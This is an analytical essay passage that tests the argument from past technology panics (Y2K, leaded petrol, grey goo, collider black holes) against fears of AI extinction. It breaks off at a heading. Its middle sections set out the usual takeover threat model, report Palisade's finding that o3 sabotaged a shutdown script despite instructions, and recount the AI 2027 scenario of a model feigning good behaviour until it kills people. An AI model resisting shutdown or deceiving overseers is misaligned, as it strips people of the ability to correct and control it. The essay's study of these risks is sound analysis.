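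Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and Quiggin asks why it could not have waited too. It probably could have saved some money by waiting, but somebody had to develop the tools and test the devices first.

In 1999, Americans spent about $195 per telephone line on Y2K, while Italians spent $97. Telephone lines are a rough proxy for the number of computer systems. If the extra $98 achieved nothing, Americans wasted about $17 billion of the $34 billion they spent that year. The comparison cannot show that the other $17 billion was wasted, because Italians spent at that rate too. Bulgaria spent only $2 per line, which makes it better evidence for Quiggin, but it also depended much less on computers.

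Engineers prevented real Y2K failures in large systems, but the fear that civilisation would collapse was unfounded and much of the checking was unnecessary. Thomas, who led Y2K work for the consultancy Deloitte, admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, but he objects to people using Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change.

Governments learned less from Y2K than they could have. Quiggin points out that an official who recommended fixing everything could take credit if nothing happened, while one who recommended doing less risked blame for any failure. Australia's official report was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, written 25 years later, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

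### What each explanation would advise about AI

If a fear about AI is likely to fade because the harm is small, governments should measure the harm and avoid rules that are hard to remove. They could give each rule an expiry date, so that its supporters have to show it still does some good before it is renewed. With an expiry date, the Comics Code's ban on horror might have ended well before 1971.

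If AI safety depends on safeguards, people need to build them while the public still cares. The forum post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* treats the Y2K effort as a model for making AI systems do what people intend. Y2K shows that governments and companies can cooperate quickly against a technical danger. But Y2K engineers knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and they could set a clock forward to see what broke. AI developers can test the systems they have, but not a more capable system that does not exist yet. Waiting to fix faults as they appear would also fail if the harm could not be reversed.

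If people are likely to get used to the harm, public calm isn't a sign of safety. Researchers would have to start measuring the harm early and continue after newspapers lose interest. In a book excerpt published by Future, Orben recommends collecting data before the next panic, which might be five or ten years away. It is already late to start with AI, since companies sell AI companion toys that nobody has properly studied, as *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) points out. But many children still don't have one, so researchers can compare them with children who do, a comparison that soon became difficult with television.

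## How the cases were chosen and what base rate they support

A count of past panics has to include alarms that proved right and dangerous technologies that alarmed nobody, for comparison. Lists of old fears rarely contain either. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Kitson (2026) writes that some "unnecessary and overblown" panic has come with every new technology, and gives the example of 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster". If Kitson is right, so is the second premise of the argument from past panics, that most alarms were false or exaggerated. But how accurate that premise looks depends on who compiled the list of panics and why.

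### How a list fills with false alarms

Lists of past fears mostly include ones that now seem quaint. The Pessimists Archive describes its subject as the history of "technophobia and moral panics", so a warning that came true hardly belongs there. Some entries in such lists are not real, such as the warning about railway madness attributed to Bavarian doctors.

People class warnings that came true as safety history rather than as panics. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had sharp, jagged particles and was harmful when it hung in the air of a workroom. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Slides on early warnings about health hazards from a British research centre on climate policy (CCCEP, 2015) quote Deane. A reader would expect to find her there rather than in a list of panics about things like the umbrella and the teddy bear.

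Survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted, makes the problem worse. People laugh at the fear of trains partly because they still travel by train. From the 1920s, many American shoe shops X-rayed customers' feet to check the fit. States began to ban the machines in 1957 because of the radiation, and few people now remember them, so an old newspaper warning about them would not amuse readers today.

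A collection of past alarms misses harms that nobody feared at first. It can also count a justified alarm as false. Anyone counting false alarms in 1930 would probably have included leaded petrol, which spread lead through cities for decades and damaged children's brains. In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious from the lead additive, and five died. New York City banned leaded petrol, but a committee appointed by the Surgeon General then found no good grounds for prohibiting it, and it stayed on sale in America for most of the century. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on the case, and The Nature Institute lists it among the volume's examples of hazards that people had been warned about.

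CFCs are a better example. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who had developed leaded petrol, presented a CFC as a new refrigerant in 1930. He inhaled some and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Nobody worried about the ozone layer until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned that CFCs could destroy it. A history of the fears that greeted new inventions would leave out CFCs, although they did damage all over the world.

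Lists also include entries that were never false alarms. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron compares fears of AI to a 1946 warning from Albert Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", and adds that they have not. But the committee said this would happen if war broke out, and there has been no nuclear war since. Miron's next example is of someone underestimating a technology rather than fearing it. Ken Olsen, a computer manufacturer, said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer at home.

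### What a fair sample would need

To get a fair sample, a researcher would have to set a rule for what counts as an alarm before looking at how the cases turned out. The rule might require that at least ten articles in one year predicted serious harm from the same technology. The rule would also have to specify how to divide the cases. Fear of railways, for example, could count as one alarm that was partly true or as five alarms, about suffocation, madness, harm to women, invisible injuries and crashes, of which the last two had a good deal of truth in them.

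The researcher would then need to read all of a fixed source. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz did something like this in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They had people label the hopes and concerns in each paragraph about AI from three decades of the *New York Times*. An article counted towards a concern if at least one of its paragraphs expressed it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that the coverage was generally more positive than negative. Someone who searched the same newspaper only for worries would have found many of them, but would not have learned that positive coverage was more common.

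Even a complete reading of a newspaper finds only the dangers that somebody reported. A second sample should therefore start from technologies instead of alarms, and record which technologies caused alarm and which did harm. It could use every invention in an old encyclopedia, for example, which would include CFCs.

Finally, someone has to code each case by recording in a standard form who warned, what they predicted and what followed. Some cases would still be hard to code. In the early 2000s, for example, people worried about "grey goo", tiny machines that might copy themselves until they had consumed everything. The engineering proved far harder than enthusiasts had expected, and nobody has built such machines. Anyone who gave a date for them was wrong, but the prediction about what they would do remains untested, as Wiener's warning was in 1970.

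### A request for a dataset, and the nearest match

In *marcel2's quick takes*, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do good as effectively as possible, asked for a dataset of this kind. The user, marcel2, was responding to people who mock fears of AI by pointing to earlier prophets of doom, and mentioned the essay by Grady and Castro. marcel2 had asked several people in AI safety whether anyone had compiled past predictions that a technology would bring catastrophe, and had found no such project. marcel2 proposed paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile them within about two months.

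Two of the suggested columns are especially useful. One would record whether several people working on the technology had thought it dangerous, and the other whether the warning could have survived scrutiny at the time, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether a warning was reasonable. But marcel2 already thought that fears of AI would compare well with most past alarms, so whoever built the dataset would need to publish the rules before collecting the cases, as Przybylski and Weinstein did for their study of video games. Otherwise sceptics could fairly distrust the dataset for the same reasons that others distrust the archive.

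The nearest match is older than the request and covers only health. Edward Lawless and his team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and they studied 45 in detail. The sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 of these, from between 1948 and 1971, and judged them with about thirty more years of evidence. They include thalidomide, asbestos and DDT, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*

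*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, reports that he found 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 not. That is 58 per cent, far from "nearly always wrong". Even if the sample were random, the real share could easily be anywhere from 40 to 75 per cent, and it was not random. Lawless's team chose cases without strict criteria and left out mine disasters, industrial fires and transport accidents, where people often have good reason for alarm.

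Mazur also looked for early signs that could have distinguished the true warnings. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those that began with a government official or a campaign group. Warnings that arrived when the news was already full of health scares proved true less often. Neither the amount of press coverage nor efforts to generate it made a difference. If the same is true of other technologies, the amount of alarm about AI is poor evidence of whether the fears are justified, but where the alarm started may be better evidence. Mazur found these patterns in only 31 cases, though, so some could be due to chance, and they need to be tested on new cases.

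### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The first volume of *Late lessons*, published in 2001 by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, was biased the other way because it included only warnings that governments had failed to act on. Anyone who took a base rate from it would conclude that alarms are always true. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

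In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner (2013) looked for such cases themselves, building on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then compared each case with the conclusions of international scientific bodies or, if there were no international reviews, with those of national bodies and journal articles.

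A case counted as a false positive if regulators acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Regulatory action included bans, restrictions and compulsory labels, and "high confidence" meant a probability of at least 67 per cent. The table gives the number of cases in each category.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
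| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu and a fungal disease of maize, so only two involved a technology. Some of these fears were reasonable at the time. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and nobody could have known in 1977 that the mechanism would not apply to people. In 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918, and the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population. Officials stopped the programme over a rare nerve disease after vaccinating about 40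 million people, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew.

They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with warnings wrongly ignored. The 88 cases cannot establish this, because critics of regulation had picked most of them as examples of needless fear. A handful of books supplied the majority, and nearly a third appear in the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The list is useful for checking the critics' judgement, but not for estimating how often alarms in general are false.

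The definition also excludes most of what people mean by a panic. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and ten of the original paper's authors withdrew their support for its findings. The case still does not count as a false positive, because no government restricted the vaccine. The fear of radio thrillers could not have counted either. The high standard of proof also lowers the number of false positives, since it is very hard to show that something is harmless, and 32 cases remained undecided.

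Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects to the "real" verdicts as well, arguing that the 2007 study labelled uncertain risks as real on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Some of the verdicts do look doubtful. The flavouring MSG, for example, is listed as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. Experts can also disagree about the same case decades later. The review of Mazur's book calls the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries false, while Hansen and Tickner leave it undecided. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so that others could try.

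Depending on the definition, the share of false alarms among the 88 cases could be as low as 5 per cent (4 cases) or as high as 68 per cent (everything except the 28 real risks). Even the higher figure damages the critics' case, because they had thought every alarm on the list was false. Accepting Cox's objection could raise that figure further.

### What an alarm is worth as evidence

Suppose that 10 per cent of new technologies will do serious harm, and that people raise an alarm about 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 90 per cent of the harmless ones, because almost anything new makes them nervous. I invented these numbers, but many people believe something similar. *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), for instance, suggests that fear of new technology is human nature and that nearly every familiar technology made some earlier generation feel threatened.

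Out of 1,000 technologies, 100 are harmful, and 95 of those cause alarm. The other 900 are harmless, and 810 of those cause alarm. So 905 technologies cause alarm, and 95 of them are harmful:

(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 10.5 per cent

Learning that people are alarmed raises the probability of harm only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the starting probability, or prior. If the prior were 50 per cent, the same alarm would raise the probability to about 51 per cent.

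In this example about 90 per cent of alarms are false, as people who argue from past panics claim, but an alarm does not make harm less likely. Most alarms are false because most technologies are harmless, and the prior of 10 per cent already reflects this. Someone who started at 10 per cent and then lowered the figure because 90 per cent of past alarms were false would count the same fact twice.

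The absence of alarm would be stronger evidence than its presence. Of the 1,000 technologies, 95 cause no alarm, and 5 of those are harmful, or about 5 per cent. A more selective kind of alarm would also be better evidence. If scientists published warnings about 60 per cent of harmful technologies and only 10 per cent of harmless ones, a published warning would raise the probability of harm from 10 to 40 per cent. Mazur's results suggest that warnings from research are more selective than others, but don't show by how much.

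### Thirty alarms without a catastrophe

Another way to get a base rate is to count catastrophes directly. Suppose a researcher finds 30 past alarms comparable to the one about AI, and no catastrophe followed any of them. If each had a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent, and smaller when *p* is higher, so the upper bound at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is about 10 per cent.

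That is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record. For a single best guess, the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession, which adds one to the number of catastrophes and two to the number of cases:

(0 + 1) ÷ (30 + 2) = 1 ÷ 32 ≈ 3 per cent

Laplace's rule treats every possible rate as equally likely before any cases are counted, so it would have given the first technology on the list a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Few people would give the umbrella so high a chance, and a lower starting estimate would give a figure below 3 per cent.

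On the other hand, the 30 alarms may provide less evidence than 30 independent cases would. Radio, comics, television and video games were all entertainment for children, and much the same people worried about them for much the same reasons. If the 30 cases provided only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the upper bound would be about 26 per cent and Laplace's rule would give about 8 per cent.

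Both figures also depend on the assumption that AI resembles the 30 earlier technologies in whatever makes a catastrophe likely. Suppose someone has walked across 30 frozen ponds in January without falling in. The same arithmetic gives a 3 per cent chance of falling through the next pond in January, but it is a poor guide to a pond in April. The walker would do better to measure the ice. Few of the old alarms were about anything that could have killed millions of people, whether or not the fear was justified, so most of them are a long way from being comparable. (An extinction would also have left nobody to add it to the list.)

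Even if the assumption holds, the result is not very reassuring, because nobody would board an aeroplane with a 3 per cent chance of crashing. To bring the upper bound below 1 per cent, the researcher would need 299 comparable alarms without a catastrophe, and no one has collected nearly that many.

### What a biased archive can still show

A defender of the Pessimists Archive can accept all of this and reply that the clippings show how easily people become alarmed, even though they were never meant to be a random sample. If newspapers once printed alarm about bicycles and the Walkman, it is no great surprise that many people now fear AI, and it wouldn't be even if AI were safe.

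This is a good reply. Many examples of alarm about harmless technologies are enough to show that such alarm is common, so it does not matter that the archive leaves out asbestos. The archive therefore supports the 90 per cent figure in the first calculation, but less firmly than it seems to. Each clipping proves only that one writer was worried, so the archive can show that somebody is nearly always alarmed without showing that most people are. Newspapers also print a great many articles, and in Fast and Horvitz's sample the hopeful coverage of AI outweighed the fearful.

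The reply also cannot lower the probability of harm much below the prior. An alarm lowers that probability only if people are less likely to raise one about harmful technologies than about harmless ones. This is possible, since for more than forty years nobody worried about CFCs and the ozone layer. But if people raised an alarm about 80 per cent of harmful technologies and 90 per cent of harmless ones, an alarm would lower the probability of harm only from 10 to 9 per cent.

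The archive therefore gives a reason to ignore how much the public worries, which supports the weak conclusion of the argument from past panics. Someone who fears AI mainly because so many other people do should fear it less after reading the clippings. But the clippings give no reason to fear it less to someone whose fear is based on how AI systems have behaved in tests.

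## Fears of extinction compared with fears of social harm

Critics of comics feared delinquency, and the signers of *The Triple Revolution* feared unemployment. Few of the old alarms predicted that a technology would kill everyone. People who worry about extinction from AI therefore object that the argument from past panics puts their fear in the wrong reference class:

1. Most past technology panics predicted damage to morals, minds, health or jobs.
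2. The failure of those predictions is evidence about other predictions of the same kind.
3. Extinction by AI would come about in a different way, and nobody could recover from it.
4. The failure of past panics is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

If this objection is right, it removes a reason for dismissing the fear, but it gives no reason to believe it.

### Goals and second chances

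Novels and radio, which set off earlier panics, have no goals and do not resist people's control. *Wizards and prophets of AI* argues that people have so far had to master only indifferent nature, whereas an AI system could understand the world and carry out plans in it. Anyone who thinks human ingenuity can overcome every obstacle should therefore worry more about a machine that acquires the same ability.

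*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual account of how AI could cause human extinction. It begins with Wiener's point that people may give a machine a goal that leaves out something they care about. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running and has more resources, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. It may also improve its own design until it is far more capable than its makers. When they notice the mistake and try to switch it off, it resists, and by then it is too capable for them to stop.

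Some evidence supports the step about resistance. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 a set of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut it down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs o3 sabotaged the script, although Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. It may only have been trying to finish the problems, but the account predicts that machines will resist shutdown for that reason. The last step has much less support, because no AI system has yet been capable enough to test it.

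Swoboda and colleagues also describe a route to extinction in which terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon. Researchers have already shown that a system for designing medicines could propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. The argument about goals does not apply to this route, because the AI needs no goals of its own, and the closest precedents are old fears about weapons.

The objection also rests on the fact that people made many dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents they survived. Parliament acted on railway brakes after 80 people died at Armagh, but nobody would be left to act after an extinction. People can also learn from smaller failures, so much depends on whether those come first. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, an AI system behaves well until it no longer needs people, then kills them. A sceptic can fairly complain that this turns good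 behaviour into a sign of danger. Researchers can partly answer the complaint by testing whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is watching.

### The extinction panic of the 1920s

The objection would be weaker if people had often predicted extinction too, and been wrong. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (M. F. Robbins, 2026) quotes an archbishop of York who preached in 1014 that the world was "nearing the end", though he was not worried about technology. The 1920s are a better precedent. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) describes them as a decade of dread after a world war and a pandemic.

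In his September 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill argued that humanity now had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". He wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a town with the force of a thousand tons of explosive. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1925 that if people learned to release the energy inside atoms, only God could save them. Some people also feared intelligent machines. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots wipe out humanity. When the play opened in Tokyo, it disturbed a biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, so much that he set out to build a friendly robot.

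Harper points out that governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, less than a year after Churchill's essay. Armies did not use poison gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. The treaty is probably only part of the reason, since each side also feared retaliation. Italy had joined the Protocol but still used gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopians, who could not retaliate with gas.

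Churchill exaggerated the immediate danger, since the gas of the 1920s could not have killed everyone. But he was right that much more powerful weapons were coming. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima 21 years later had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and the plutonium core of the Nagasaki bomb was not much bigger than an orange.

Harper concludes that people are bad at predicting doom, but also that today's problems are new and that governments should take existential risks from AI seriously. He therefore disagrees with anyone who cites the 1920s as proof that there is nothing to worry about.

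The political scientist John Mueller is more dismissive. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) lists experts who wrongly expected catastrophe, including Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. These failed predictions are good evidence against being certain of doom, but weaker evidence that the danger was small, because someone who gave nuclear war a 20 per cent chance would also have thought it probably wouldn't happen.

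Nobody would be left to study an extinction, so near misses are often better evidence of the risk than survival is. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. If a different officer might have guessed wrong, the Cold War was more dangerous than its peaceful end suggests.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Yet Lewis also says that nuclear weapons posed a real existential threat, which governments reduced by dismantling many of them. His history therefore includes a justified fear, one of the few in it about destruction on this scale. One of his examples of a false alarm is also doubtful. He contrasts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people with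 a Covid-19 death toll of 7 million. That figure counts only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

### Burning air, grey goo and black holes

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists in Berkeley, California, to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the heat would cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this practically impossible.

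Teller and two colleagues set out the full calculation in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Fusion could spread through the air only if it released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. They compared the two rates at a range of temperatures, using deliberately high estimates of how readily nitrogen fuses. The losses were always greater. The three still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

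The fear of grey goo, tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, also began with a calculation. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler supposed that a machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had enough materials.

Real machines would need energy and would run out of materials. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that fast-spreading goo would give off enough heat for people to notice, and that goo slow enough to avoid early detection would take about 20 months to finish. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix added that manufacturers had no reason to build machines that could use whatever materials were around them, since fixed factory machinery would be simpler and more efficient. Neither argument rules out someone building such machines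 to do harm. People stopped worrying mainly because nobody knew how to make them.

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two of them sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop it. Physicists who reviewed the collider's safety for CERN, which runs it, replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years. They estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced as many such collisions as about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programmes would.

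This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. Astronomers can see that such stars have survived for a very long time.

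A reassuring calculation may be wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million, because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered the possibility of such mistakes in safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the real risk is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate. This is a good reason to want several independent arguments, which the collider had.

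### The missing calculation for AI

Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Teller and his colleagues knew the relevant physics, and could make pessimistic assumptions and still get a safe answer. No theory predicts from an AI system's training what it will do in every new situation, and the outcome also depends on what people let it control. If researchers assume the worst about both, the result is extinction, so the method gives no reassurance.

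Physicists could cite cosmic rays, which have long struck Earth at higher energies than particle colliders produce, as evidence that colliders were safe. There is no equivalent evidence for AI. People have become far more capable than other animals and have driven many species extinct, mostly without meaning to. But that is a single example, and animals shaped by evolution may be a poor guide to machines that people train.

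The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of the most careful attempts at an estimate in 2021. He divided the danger up to 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and act on a high level: 65 per cent.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80 per cent.
3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40 per cent.
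4. Some of the unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways: 65 per cent.
5. As a result, humanity permanently loses control of its future: 40 per cent.
6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The probabilities are his judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives less than 2 per cent, and raising each by ten gives about 13 per cent, with the last capped at 100.

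### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such chains of reasoning are a bad habit. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of extinction from AI "unmoored" from the history of technology and other subjects, and complained that they add one dubious assumption to another. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined because he thinks debates reward point-scoring, but he repeated that most of the doom scenarios were preposterous.

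Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, so intelligence is not a substance that a machine can have more of. He also argues that such a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, a machine could not work out how to defeat humanity by thinking alone.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent" in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. The models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He expects progress to slow eventually but sees no reason for it to stop just below human ability. He also pointed out that in 2022 Pinker doubted larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and by October 2026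 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander's argument about progress is stronger than Pinker's. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because designing a pathogen or a robot factory, unlike doing mathematics, requires a laboratory. An AI system might run many experiments at once, or persuade people to run them, though this would take time and give others a chance to notice.

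Pinker had also argued, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and that people associate the two because evolution gave us both. Swoboda and colleagues' account does not depend on such a desire, since a machine could seek power simply because power would help it finish its task. Pinker also thought that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone was unlikely to misunderstand its instructions. But o3 tampered with the timer even though it understood that the user did not want it to.

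Pinker (2026) returned to the argument on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He opened with the ending of *AI 2027* in which the machines cover the prairies with factories and solar panels, then kill almost everyone with biological weapons. He noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, which *AI 2027* had given as the most likely year for the arrival of extremely capable AI, was about six weeks away. In the scenario, the killing happens in 2030.

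Hollis Robbins's satirical summary of both sides, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), reports that Pinker dismissed odds like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". It also reports his most practical argument, that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, so a machine that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply. Alexander answers that people will hand over control, and in *AI 2027* people let the machines build their own industry before the killing starts. Pinker's argument is therefore strong while people run the mines, chip factories and power stations, but it weakens as robots take over that work, a shift that governments could measure. It also doesn't address the risk that a person will use AI to start a plague.

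The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, demands extraordinary evidence for the extraordinary claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the best-known book making that claim, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on parables and analogies. Barnett and his coauthors have an interest in the question, since their critics say their work will destroy the world, but they are right that parables are poor support for near certainty.

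Someone who says only that the danger is serious has less to prove. It would also be extraordinary if people could indefinitely control machines that were better than them at almost everything, and nobody has evidence that they can. In most industries, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to do something dangerous. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and CERN did not ask its critics to prove that a black hole would form.

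### Low odds and high stakes

Some people think extinction deserves attention even if it is unlikely, because so many people would die. Suppose that the chance is 1 per cent and that some safety measure would remove a tenth of it. With 8 billion people alive, the measure would save 8 million lives on average:

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 8,000,000

Sceptics reply that this reasoning would justify acting on any sufficiently dire story. Yudkowsky himself gave the best-known example, Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can claim a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

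The strength of this reply depends on the probability of extinction and on whom we count. If the chance were one in a billion, the same safety measure would save less than one life on average, so the size of the disaster would not justify much expense. But some philosophers also count everyone who might live in the future. If that is ten million billion people, the measure would save a million lives on average at the same odds. The answer then depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate, and the sceptics are right to distrust it.

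Estimates for AI are usually much higher. *Wizards and prophets of AI* contrasts Alexander's estimate of 33 per cent with that of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which seemed to be under 2 per cent. People insure their houses against fire, even though a fire in any one year is far less likely than that. Pinker could answer that insurers have records of fires, while Aaronson's figure, like other such estimates, is a feeling expressed as a number. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high, so this is no reason to treat the risk as zero. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that it would be wrong to dismiss the prospect of superintelligence, because many well-informed people take it seriously.

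Talking about doom may itself do harm. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the grim future was a reason to look after themselves and those they loved. The survey does not show that warnings caused this attitude, since these people may already have been gloomy. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that the constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's existing harms worse. However, Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment. They think ChatGPT is a better explanation.

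A long delay in developing AI could also lead to deaths, because AI might help to prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill millions. The burden a precaution imposes therefore matters. The physicists of 1942 and the scientists at CERN investigated disasters they thought almost impossible, because checking took little effort, and then went ahead. Testing whether AI systems resist being switched off also takes little effort, while halting their development for decades would require much greater sacrifices. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent can consistently support the tests and oppose the halt.

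## Warnings from AI's builders, and whether "moral panic" describes them

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it or used to. By contrast, the people who campaigned against comics did not draw them, and railway companies did not warn that trains might kill everyone. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability and did not say how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed about both could sign.

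Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for research on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. LeCun does not share their worry.

The warnings became much louder in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reported in *Top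 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk urged the industry to slow down. In October, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" at about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

### What 1,580 researchers said

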